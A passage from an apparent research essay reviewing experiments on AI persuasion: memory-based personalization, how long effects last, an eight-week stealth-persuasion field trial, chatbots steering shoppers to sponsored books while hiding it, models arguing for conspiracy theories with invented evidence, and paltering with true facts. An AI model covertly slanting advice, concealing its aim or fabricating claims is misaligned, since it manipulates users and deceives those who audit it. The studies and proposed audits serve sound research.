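People also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice after a week with the AI that had memory or the one that had no information about them. This didn't happen to people whose AI had the questionnaire profile. The researchers suggest that an AI reciting facts from a form seems more like a machine and so competes less with human advisors. For a society trying to reflect, losing those other sources of advice could matter more than an AI being a few points more persuasive in any one conversation.

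*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, with 20 daily sessions. Giving the AI access to earlier chats made people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool and to regard AI as conscious, but it did not make the AI more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health. Neither trial tested whether remembering earlier chats helps an AI change someone's mind. Even Kalla's field experiment on stealth persuasion, which measured trust in the assistant, lasted only eight weeks.

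Developers are already working on persuasive systems for long-term use. *MERIT* (2026) describes one that records which persuasive strategies worked on a particular person, and why, over several years of interactions. The language model doesn't change, so a regulator who tested only the model would miss what the system had recorded about that person.

Unlike a demographic profile, such a record contains evidence about what persuades the person. Suppose an advisor has one conversation a day with a user for three years and rotates among eight styles of argument. It would try each style about 137 times. If the user's response to a single conversation has a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for each style is 15/√137, or about 1.3 points. The advisor could detect that stories shift this user's views four or five points more than statistics do. Learning would be slower with a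 real user, who doesn't give ratings after every chat and would change over three years. But no published experiment has given a persuader nearly this much practice on one person.

### Which self should the advisor serve?

Personalization could also protect people, if it kept an advisor's advice in line with what its user cares about. The philosopher Benjamin Lang thinks it could, but only if the advisor can work out which version of the user to serve. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), Lang imagines an advisor that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they aspire to be. If the user asked whether to eat the meat that a generous host had cooked, the advisor would give the answer most likely to bring them closer to the person they aspire to be.

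But aspirations are often vague or contradictory, and they change. The advisor can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values the user holds now. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between the two the Anchoring Problem.

Both options look bad when a user is reflecting on their views. An advisor anchored to the user's original opinions would reinforce the ones the user had set out to examine. An advisor that kept updating to match the user's current views would have no safeguard against its own influence. Suppose a user begins the year wanting to become more devout, but by summer, after many conversations with the advisor, wants to spend less time on religion. The advisor updates its model and starts helping with the new aim. It serves what the user wants at each step, even though it may have caused the change.

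Lang proposes "co-reasoning" as a solution. The advisor would point out conflicts between the user's old aim, new aim and actual behaviour, and discuss whether the user has reconsidered or just finds the old aim hard to live up to. It would accept a radical change only with a radical justification, such as an experience that transformed the person's outlook. This should make it harder to hijack someone's values unnoticed. But co-reasoning requires the advisor to be competent across all of philosophy and to judge which of a person's changes are genuine. A biased advisor could question every change it disliked and let the others pass. Rahman and colleagues' participants noticed that the AI had influenced them and moved towards it anyway, so making people aware of the influence may not be enough.

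### How much depends on memory

When an AI tries to change political opinions and personalizes with the kind of facts found on a form, personalization seems to account for very little of its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added 0.43 points, about 5 percent of their models' average effect of 9.4. The share could be much larger for a choice about the user's own life. In the investment experiment, the AI achieved about two-thirds of the total movement of 1.48 without personal facts, and those facts added the other third (0.50).

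Deleting an advisor's memory would therefore leave most of the measured influence in place. It would also rule out the kind of advisor Lang hopes for, which has to remember what its user once cared about. A human-level cap would probably not require deleting memory, since spouses and old friends know people better than any current assistant does. But each of them knows only a few people that well, while one company's assistant could know hundreds of millions.

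No one has yet run the necessary experiment on people who have used the same assistant for a year or more. Researchers would randomly decide whether the assistant could use its memories of each person and which side it would argue on questions that matter to that person. Until someone runs this experiment, the 5 percent figure should not be applied to an advisor that has known its user for years.

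## Do the effects last, and do they appear in ordinary use?

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far within minutes of conversations they had paid people to have. Sceptics can object that the effects may fade before anyone acts on them, and that few people would have such conversations of their own accord.

### What is left months later

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. In a follow-up to their 2026 experiments on British policy proposals, 2,782 people rated the proposals again five to ten months after their conversations.

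| | Effect straight after (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect is small but probably real, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect may have vanished. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

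Opinions seem to slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. If only 39 percent of the effect survived each month, less than 0.01 percent would remain after ten months, but about 14 percent did. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and issues. Hackenburg and colleagues think the surviving effect also counts against the idea that participants were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

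Two smaller studies come closer to what people would discuss in a period of reflection. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to shift the moral judgements of about fifty people. On an index of how far people moved in the intended direction, it scored 0.11 higher than a neutral chatbot immediately afterwards and 0.13 higher two weeks later. This suggests that the effect did not fade, but the later result was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had removed two outliers.

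*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a study of 400 people, some of whom had a reflective conversation with an AI. The conversation raised their intellectual humility (roughly, their readiness to accept that they might be wrong) by about 0.4 SD, and the gain was the same two weeks later. Perhaps a habit of thought lasts longer than an opinion about the pension age, though two weeks is a short follow-up.

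Fading also matters less if the advisor can talk to the person repeatedly. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone 10 points, and 40 percent of the total shift remains by the next conversation. The total shift is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off at about 16.7. Real people would probably move less each time, since they would already know the arguments and have less room left on the scale.

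The effect on a decision also depends on when the decision is made. A referendum in the week after people consulted their advisors would reflect most of the change in opinion, and an irreversible choice would stand even after opinions drifted back. If the referendum were held ten months later, it would reflect about a seventh of the change, provided nobody consulted an advisor in the meantime.

### Eight weeks of passing remarks

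Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice and file uploads. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who could bring along a file of preferences from their usual AI. After participants had used the platform for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups in August 2026:

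- 1,422 people used an assistant that stealthily argued against their view on one policy for eight weeks;
- 1,106 people used an unmodified assistant;
- 632 people used the unmodified assistant and then, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The researchers expected opinions on it to be easy to change, because politicians seldom discuss it and its supporters come from both parties. It also fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. When such a conversation arose, the stealth assistant was supposed to add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once, and otherwise to leave the subject alone. Everyone received $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

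| | Effect on views of UBI (SD) | Effect on support for $1,500 a month (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The stealth effect is 0.05 points on a five-point scale, barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.49 points for the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the stealth effect grew over time.

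### Why the remarks did so little

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI. After five weeks only a third had, so for all three groups they added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. The share rose to 60 percent, but the assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations.

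The assistant had few opportunities to raise UBI. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 percent. Other political topics would have offered even fewer, since immigration came up in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent. The assistant raised UBI in only 11 percent of the conversations in which a classifier judged that it could have.

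But scarcity explains only part of the result. With the stealth instruction, the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side at least once was 51 percentage points higher. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. That is twice the average for the whole group, but the open conversation's effect was still about five times as large.

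One reason is that the remarks were slight. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. When the assistant argued against UBI, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits first.

Timing probably explains some of the rest of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the stealth group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier, so the effect on them had partly faded. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect on those who heard the argument was about 0.14 SD. These people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about, so the figure is only suggestive. But if the open conversation's effect had faded as the effect of the GPT-4o conversations did, it too would have been about 0.14 SD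 after a month. A second survey four weeks later would have measured the fading, but the researchers cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

Hearing more of the assistant's remarks did not seem to persuade people more. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't work, because the whole stealth group averaged 1.2 such conversations for an effect of 0.034 SD. One more might therefore add about 0.03 SD, which is within the margin of error. The experiment also did not test the effect of long weekly arguments with the assistant.

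### What users noticed

Even though these remarks were sparse, the stealth group was more likely than people who used the unmodified assistant to say that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks.

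People rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher than a non-political chat for trying to persuade them. That difference was about twelve times as large as under stealth, while the persuasive effect was about ten times as large, so stealth hardly reduced how much people noticed the attempt to persuade them per unit of persuasion.

Kalla and his co-authors conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. Outsiders could also detect the change by sending the chatbot the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers. The researchers acknowledge that a determined company could do more than they did, for instance by training the model to persuade. But they also paid people to keep using the platform and added features that steered them towards economics, which probably created more opportunities to persuade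 them than ordinary use would.

### Campaign texts and fake accounts

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, much as Simon does. In recent elections, voters often did not receive the messages meant to persuade them.

In April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor in a Wisconsin Supreme Court election used a virtual assistant to text undecided voters. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000, or about 1 percent, replied. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that got replies from 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged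 for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

The campaigns' AI systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, but voters mostly ignored them.

Low reply rates are weak evidence of how persuasive the AI was, because most voters never interacted with it. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explains that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. The reply rate therefore mainly measures the appeal of that first text. The election results are also weak evidence, because even large shifts among so few people would barely have changed the average.

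Tadepalli also looks for AI's influence in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of it. If the advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but polls go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could hide a one-point swing. The advertisements were also one-way messages, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be less persuasive than conversations.

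Foreign influence operations provide a third kind of evidence. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, from 2024, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report is now old and covers only operations that OpenAI had caught. Tadepalli's other example is several hundred fake accounts that the Midas Project found arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind but has no measurements.

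The evidence from politics supports Simon's view that attention is the scarce resource, but it doesn't show that voters resist AI once they are talking to it. Simon and Tadepalli both cite an experiment during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences between candidates more than political advertisements typically do.

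### When people ask for advice

A stranger's text message is a poor model of an advisor because the recipient never asked for it. A smaller test within the field experiment comes closer. In July 2026, before the UBI test began, Kalla and his co-authors paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They randomly assigned 4,423 people to either a balanced assistant or a slanted one secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health.

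The slanted assistant was instructed to sound like a thoughtful, well-read friend. It was not to bring up harms itself, and if the user mentioned one, it was to acknowledge the point briefly and return to the benefits. It also steered web searches towards favourable studies. An assistant could follow these instructions without saying anything false.

| Time of survey | Effect of the slant (SD) |
|---|---|
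| During the test | 0.168 |
| Three weeks later | 0.101 |
| Five to eight weeks later | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| Nine weeks later | 0.03 |

The first effect was five times as large as that of eight weeks of remarks about UBI. About 60 percent of it remained after three weeks, but by nine weeks it was indistinguishable from zero. The slant changed beliefs about the evidence more than opinions about policy. People's agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 SD and was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. Their views on banning social media for children under 16 did not detectably change.

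The comparison with a balanced assistant separates the effect of the slant from the effect of talking about the subject. The researchers did not test the opposite slant, so a full reversal test isn't possible. If an assistant with the opposite slant had moved people equally far the other way, the two groups would have ended up about a third of a standard deviation apart. The researchers did not preregister their analysis of this test, which makes it somewhat less reliable than the main experiment.

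In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied people who wanted a recommendation. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Behind the scenes, the software randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better than the rest. Some participants used a search engine and others talked to one of five recent AI models.

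| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book (%) |
|---|---|
| Search engine that put sponsored books first | 22.4 |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally | 26.8 |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2 |
| Same assistant, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 |
| Assistant told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7 |

Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, their merits can't explain these differences. If 73 percent of shoppers would have picked an unsponsored book with the neutral assistant, the persuasive one redirected nearly half of them, and the one that concealed its aim redirected about a fifth. Only 22 percent of people who used the persuasive assistant, and 15 percent of those who used the one that concealed its aim, reported noticing any bias. The drop with the labels could be due to chance.

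The assistants played down unsponsored books by giving them short, flat descriptions or adding caveats, and these two tactics had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues did not assign the tactics at random, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the choices.

Choosing a book is an easy decision to influence because a reader may be equally happy with any of several novels, and a poor choice costs only a few dollars. Participants who had talked to a persuasive assistant were about as likely as the others to keep their book when the researchers offered them $1 instead. When they learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. Most people would take a choice about humanity's future more seriously, but they might still find several options equally plausible, and an advisor could then sway them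 by describing one at greater length.

An advisor needs a hidden aim to do this deliberately, but ordinary advice already looks much like persuasion. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and artificial users, starting from questions that people had posted on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. When the models were not instructed to persuade, 99.96 percent of their replies contained at least one recognised persuasive technique, compared with 63.4 percent of popular human replies to the same posts.

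That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of 40 techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, so almost any helpful answer would count. Poungpeth and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and the models may have used the techniques to support many different conclusions. The effect of telling the models to persuade is more informative. Invitations to reflect on the question fell from about 21 percent of replies to under 4 percent, while logical argument rose from 69 to 77 percent. An assistant told to persuade would therefore still sound reasoned, but it might stop asking users to think for themselves.

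### Which setting a period of reflection resembles

Today, most people rarely ask an AI about politics. Kalla and his co-authors cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75 percent. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss these topics about thirty times a year, although a politically engaged minority probably accounts for much of the total.

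In a period of reflection, people would bring the disputed question to the advisor themselves. The advisor would not have to wait for a conversation about household budgets to turn to the future of humanity, so the scarcity of openings, which halved the stealth effect, would offer little protection. It could also respond with several hundred words instead of a sentence or two, and users would have less reason to find an argument suspicious or out of place.

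The social media test is probably the best available guide to what would happen, because the users discussed the subject directly and did not know about the slant. If the standard deviation is 30 points, its effect of 0.168 SD would be about 5 points on a 100-point scale. That is about half the effect of the open conversation about UBI, which suggests that a covertly slanted advisor would be less persuasive than an open advocate but far more persuasive than an assistant that makes passing remarks. Both figures could be wrong for a question people had cared about for years.

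Sceptics could reply that payment still makes all these settings artificial. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14-minute conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. But participants in their 2025 experiments earned their full fee after two exchanges and averaged seven, which suggests that getting people to start is harder than getting them to continue. Many citizens avoid politics now and might avoid moral philosophy even more, so they might never start. Advisors would then have little direct influence on them, but the minority who did take part would do the reflecting, and they would consult their advisors at length.

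The weak effect of passing remarks makes advisors easier to check. Auditors could worry less about a stray sentence in a conversation about recipes and concentrate on what advisors tell people who ask about the decisions at stake. In the shopping experiment, even the assistants that concealed their aim wrote 29 more words about each sponsored book than about the others. An auditor could look for the same imbalance by asking an advisor to describe several possible futures and comparing the lengths of the descriptions.

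## Do persuasive advisors leave people better informed?

Stafford welcomes persuasive models because they change minds by giving people information. If that information is true and relevant, people who change their minds should end up knowing more. Researchers can check this only on questions with a known answer, and many have tested it on conspiracy theories.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

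In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had ChatGPT argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief in the theories fell by 20 percent on average and had not significantly recovered two months later, according to *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). The model is long out of date, but later experiments confirmed the effect and traced it to the facts and evidence the AI supplied.

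An AI that relies on facts to persuade should be less persuasive in the days after a shocking event, when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, just after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 Americans for the first study and 1,042 for the second, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. Some talked with a model that argued against their theory, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked with a model about an unrelated subject.

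Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 points after Kirk's death. The list of facts lowered it by only about 1 point each time. A list can't respond to a particular person's theory, and in the Trump case the model had few facts to offer. It spent more of the conversation urging caution about what was still unknown and asking people what evidence would change their minds. Trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting did not detectably rise, which seems reasonable because officials had offered hardly any explanation.

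The evidence is mixed on whether these conversations made people more careful in general. Two months after the Trump experiment, police charged a second man with trying to assassinate Trump. Participants who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about that incident. But the Kirk conversation had no detectable effect on what people believed about a church shooting that happened in Michigan a few weeks later.

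### The same models arguing for the conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) applied the reversal test to beliefs about conspiracy theories. In the study, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned a model that argued for or against it. A fact-checking system classed 91 percent of the theories as false, so an advisor that informed people should have lowered belief on average, whichever side it argued.

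The table shows changes in belief on a 100-point scale, where a plus sign means that belief in the conspiracy increased. The researchers used no control group, because people in earlier experiments hardly changed their beliefs after an unrelated chat.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | Pull | Common movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 12.9 | +0.8 |
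| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 7.8 | −3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 20.2 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 20.7 | −4.6 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 19.7 | +1.2 |

Except where the researchers required accuracy, the pull was at least four times the common movement. People mostly moved in the direction the model was instructed to push them, much as they did in Liu and colleagues' quiz. About 23 percent of the checkable claims that standard GPT-4o made in support of the conspiracies were false. The newer models were allowed to invent evidence, and 89 percent of Gemini's claims in support of the conspiracies were false.

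When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it instead argued against the theory in most conversations and refused outright in others, so belief in it fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this kind of instruction, but the other three companies had not done so.

Some results were more encouraging than the averages. When the safeguard-free model argued against a theory, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points toward its position, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. A corrective conversation straight after the misleading one lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its original level. After a debunking conversation, the share of people willing to post publicly in favour of the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points, whereas no model that argued for a theory raised it by more than 9.

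Correction worked because the researchers had everyone talk to a second AI that could identify the false claims. A misled user of an ordinary advisor would first need a reason to look for a correction. In the first two experiments, people thought the model gave stronger arguments and more new information when it promoted a conspiracy than when it debunked one, and they rated it as no more biased. This preference did not appear when the researchers pooled all four experiments. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, though frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

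### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments on British political issues and rated 81 percent as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply plenty of facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. That version was also about 13 points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive draft lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

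Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive an AI would be if it combined the most persuasive choices of model, training, instructions and personalization. It would move people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would also make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate instead of 16 percent. A person would therefore receive about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1. Whether that person is better informed afterward depends on whether they can tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

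Listeners apparently can't tell when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments against expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly the listener felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, so the share of inaccurate claims explained only about 0.25% of the variation in that feeling. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as accurate claims were, and about as closely associated with persuasion.

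This weakens Stafford's hope that people would stop trusting a model that made things up. Distrust is also a crude protection, because it can make people resist sound arguments as well as false ones. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers had ChatGPT try to correct people's economic misconceptions and told it not to deceive them. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased, even though it was arguing for the consensus among economists.

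However, the models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from false claims. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, and it persuaded people no better than the same model told to supply real information. Falsehoods may be a by-product of making a lot of claims. If so, a company could make its advisor more accurate without making it much less persuasive. GPT-4o was about as good at debunking conspiracy theories when it had to be truthful as when it didn't.

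Whether persuasive advisors leave people better informed also depends on what those people would otherwise have heard. Some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Much ordinary political advocacy is misleading too, so a citizen who consulted one of the more accurate models instead of reading a campaign leaflet might well end up better informed.

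### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how models argue for real candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the AI to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

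In the United States, the conversations moved people 2 to 3 points towards the AI's candidate on a 100-point preference scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that about a third of this effect remained a month later. The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The next table compares people who talked to a candidate's AI with people who talked to the rival's.

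| | Extra votes for the left-leaning candidate (pp) | Extra votes for the right-leaning candidate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1 (Harris) | 2.2 (Trump) |
| Canada | 8.4 (Carney) | 9.8 (Poilievre) |
| Poland | 9.5 (Trzaskowski) | 6.3 (Nawrocki) |

Each figure is the full gap between two opposed advisors, so the pull as defined earlier is half as large. In Canada and Poland that is 3 to 5 percentage points, enough to decide a close election if everyone had such a conversation and the effect lasted until polling day.

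In all three countries, the AI made less accurate claims when it supported the right-leaning candidate. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the gap was 22.5 points in the United States, about 6 in Poland and about 3 in Canada. Lin and colleagues used another AI to rate accuracy, so they checked it for political bias by showing 80 of its ratings to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. The group's average judgment agreed with each rating. Twelve other models also produced less accurate opening arguments for Trump than for Harris.

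Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven, so they distort more when they lack good material for their assigned side. The inaccuracy did not clearly make the AI less persuasive. The share of people who said they would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Trump AI. The share for Harris rose by 2.1 points after conversations with the pro-Harris AI, and the difference could easily be chance. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre AI was slightly less accurate than the pro-Carney AI but seems to have persuaded at least as many people.

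The AI's persuasiveness depended partly on facts, or what sounded like facts. When researchers told the AI in the Canadian experiment to avoid facts and evidence, the rise in intended votes for Poilievre fell from 7.2 to 2.5 points. The claims it still made were also somewhat less accurate.

### How true claims can mislead

An advisor that never said anything false could still mislead people. David Rand, a senior author of the voter study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

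The truth-only experiment on conspiracy theories shows that an advisor can mislead people by leaving things out. Telling the model to be accurate cut false claims for the conspiracies from 23 to 6 percent and the persuasive effect from 11.9 to 4.6 points. The effect fell partly because the model sometimes started to lay out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief by roughly 8 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model might truthfully say that the US government has run secret experiments on its own citizens and let the listener draw conclusions about the vapour trails behind aircraft.

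A simple model shows how selecting true facts can shift a listener's belief. Suppose 20 true facts bear on a policy, ten in favour and ten against, and each shifts a listener's odds by a factor of 1.3 in its own direction. Someone who starts at 50 percent and hears all 20 stays at 50 percent. If they hear only six favourable facts, they end at odds of 1.3⁶, or about 4.8 to 1, which is 83 percent. If they hear only six unfavourable facts, they end at 17 percent.

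Now suppose most of the facts favor one side, and an honest advocate for the weaker side can find only two that help. Those two facts bring the listener to odds of 1.69 to 1, or 63 percent. A rule against false claims therefore restrains an advocate most when the evidence is one-sided, as it is for most conspiracy theories, and hardly at all when each side has plenty of true things to say.

One of Lin and colleagues' experiments comes close to the balanced case. In Massachusetts, an AI argued for or against a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Its claims had a median accuracy of 90 out of 100, with no significant difference between the two sides. Yet the effect on support reached double digits on a 100-point scale, several times the effect on preferences between Harris and Trump. People probably had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump, but the AI did not need to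 distort the facts to persuade them.

A listener who knew that the advisor was choosing its facts could allow for this when judging its case. If the advisor could easily find six good points for either side, hearing six for one side is almost no evidence that that side is right. But the listener would have to know roughly how many good points the other side had, and people often consult an advisor because they don't know this.

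### Advice on moral questions

A period of reflection would be largely about values, and nobody could fact-check the answers. People might adopt an advisor's moral view because they considered its reasons and found them good, or they might defer to the advisor and adopt the view because it was recommended. Landes and colleagues ran three experiments with everyday dilemmas to find out which happens.

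In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for keeping the promise and four for taking the money. In the first experiment, 189 people read one kind of advice on six such dilemmas. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, others from a philosopher with a doctorate. The two kinds of advice left people about 13 points apart on a 100-point scale from the selfish choice to the generous one. The supposed source made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

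The second experiment had 490 participants, who answered a dilemma before and after receiving advice. After their first answer, they tried out the advisor on problems of their own. For half of them, the researchers had secretly instructed the advisor to be useless. For example, it told one participant with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Everyone then received the same prepared advice on the original dilemma.

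| Advisor's earlier performance | Change after generous advice | Change after selfish advice | Pull | Common movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +6.2 | −17.6 | 11.9 | −5.7 |
| Absurd | +11.5 | −17.6 | 14.5 | −3.1 |

Plus signs here mean movement towards the generous choice. Which choice the advisor argued for mattered far more than anything common to both kinds of advice. An advisor that had given ridiculous advice a few minutes earlier was not detectably less persuasive, though participants trusted it much less. The shared movement towards selfishness under both kinds of advice is hard to interpret because the experiment had no control group. Participants may also have leaned towards the generous choice to begin with, leaving them less room to move that way.

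That result could mean that people ignored the source and judged the reasons. In the third experiment, 663 people received only selfish advice, but the reasons given for it varied. One version gave the original good reasons. Another gave a bare recommendation and then restated the dilemma to fill the space. A third gave nonsense reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated when sold for only $200.

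The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish choice. The good reasons were not significantly more persuasive. The nonsense moved people 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. They cite an experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2026) in which adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma did not make it more persuasive either.

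The evidence for deference is weaker than it looks. Judging by the averages, the good reasons moved people about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation, but the researchers had planned the sample to detect a difference of about 8 or 9 points in the final answers. Restating the dilemma also reminded people of the $100, which is the main reason to break the promise. People can supply the reasons themselves in a dilemma this familiar, but that would be harder if an advisor told them, without explanation, that a larger, less happy population would be better than a smaller, happier one.

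Still, the backfire suggests that people notice absurd arguments, which a human-level advisor would seldom make. The danger would come from flawed arguments that seem sound, and the experiment did not test those.

### Telling informing from steering without an answer key

The reversal test shows that advice can shift moral judgements in either direction, but it can't show whether people responded to reasons. Researchers would have to add something to the test to distinguish informing people from steering them on moral questions.

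A study could also let people hear the other side. Suppose advisors arguing for and against a moral claim leave two groups 24 points apart, and each group then talks to the opposite advisor. If the gap shrinks to 2 points, the first advisor's influence depended mainly on what it had left out. If it only shrinks to 15, people have become attached to whatever they heard first, which would be worrying in a society where most people start with the same advisor.

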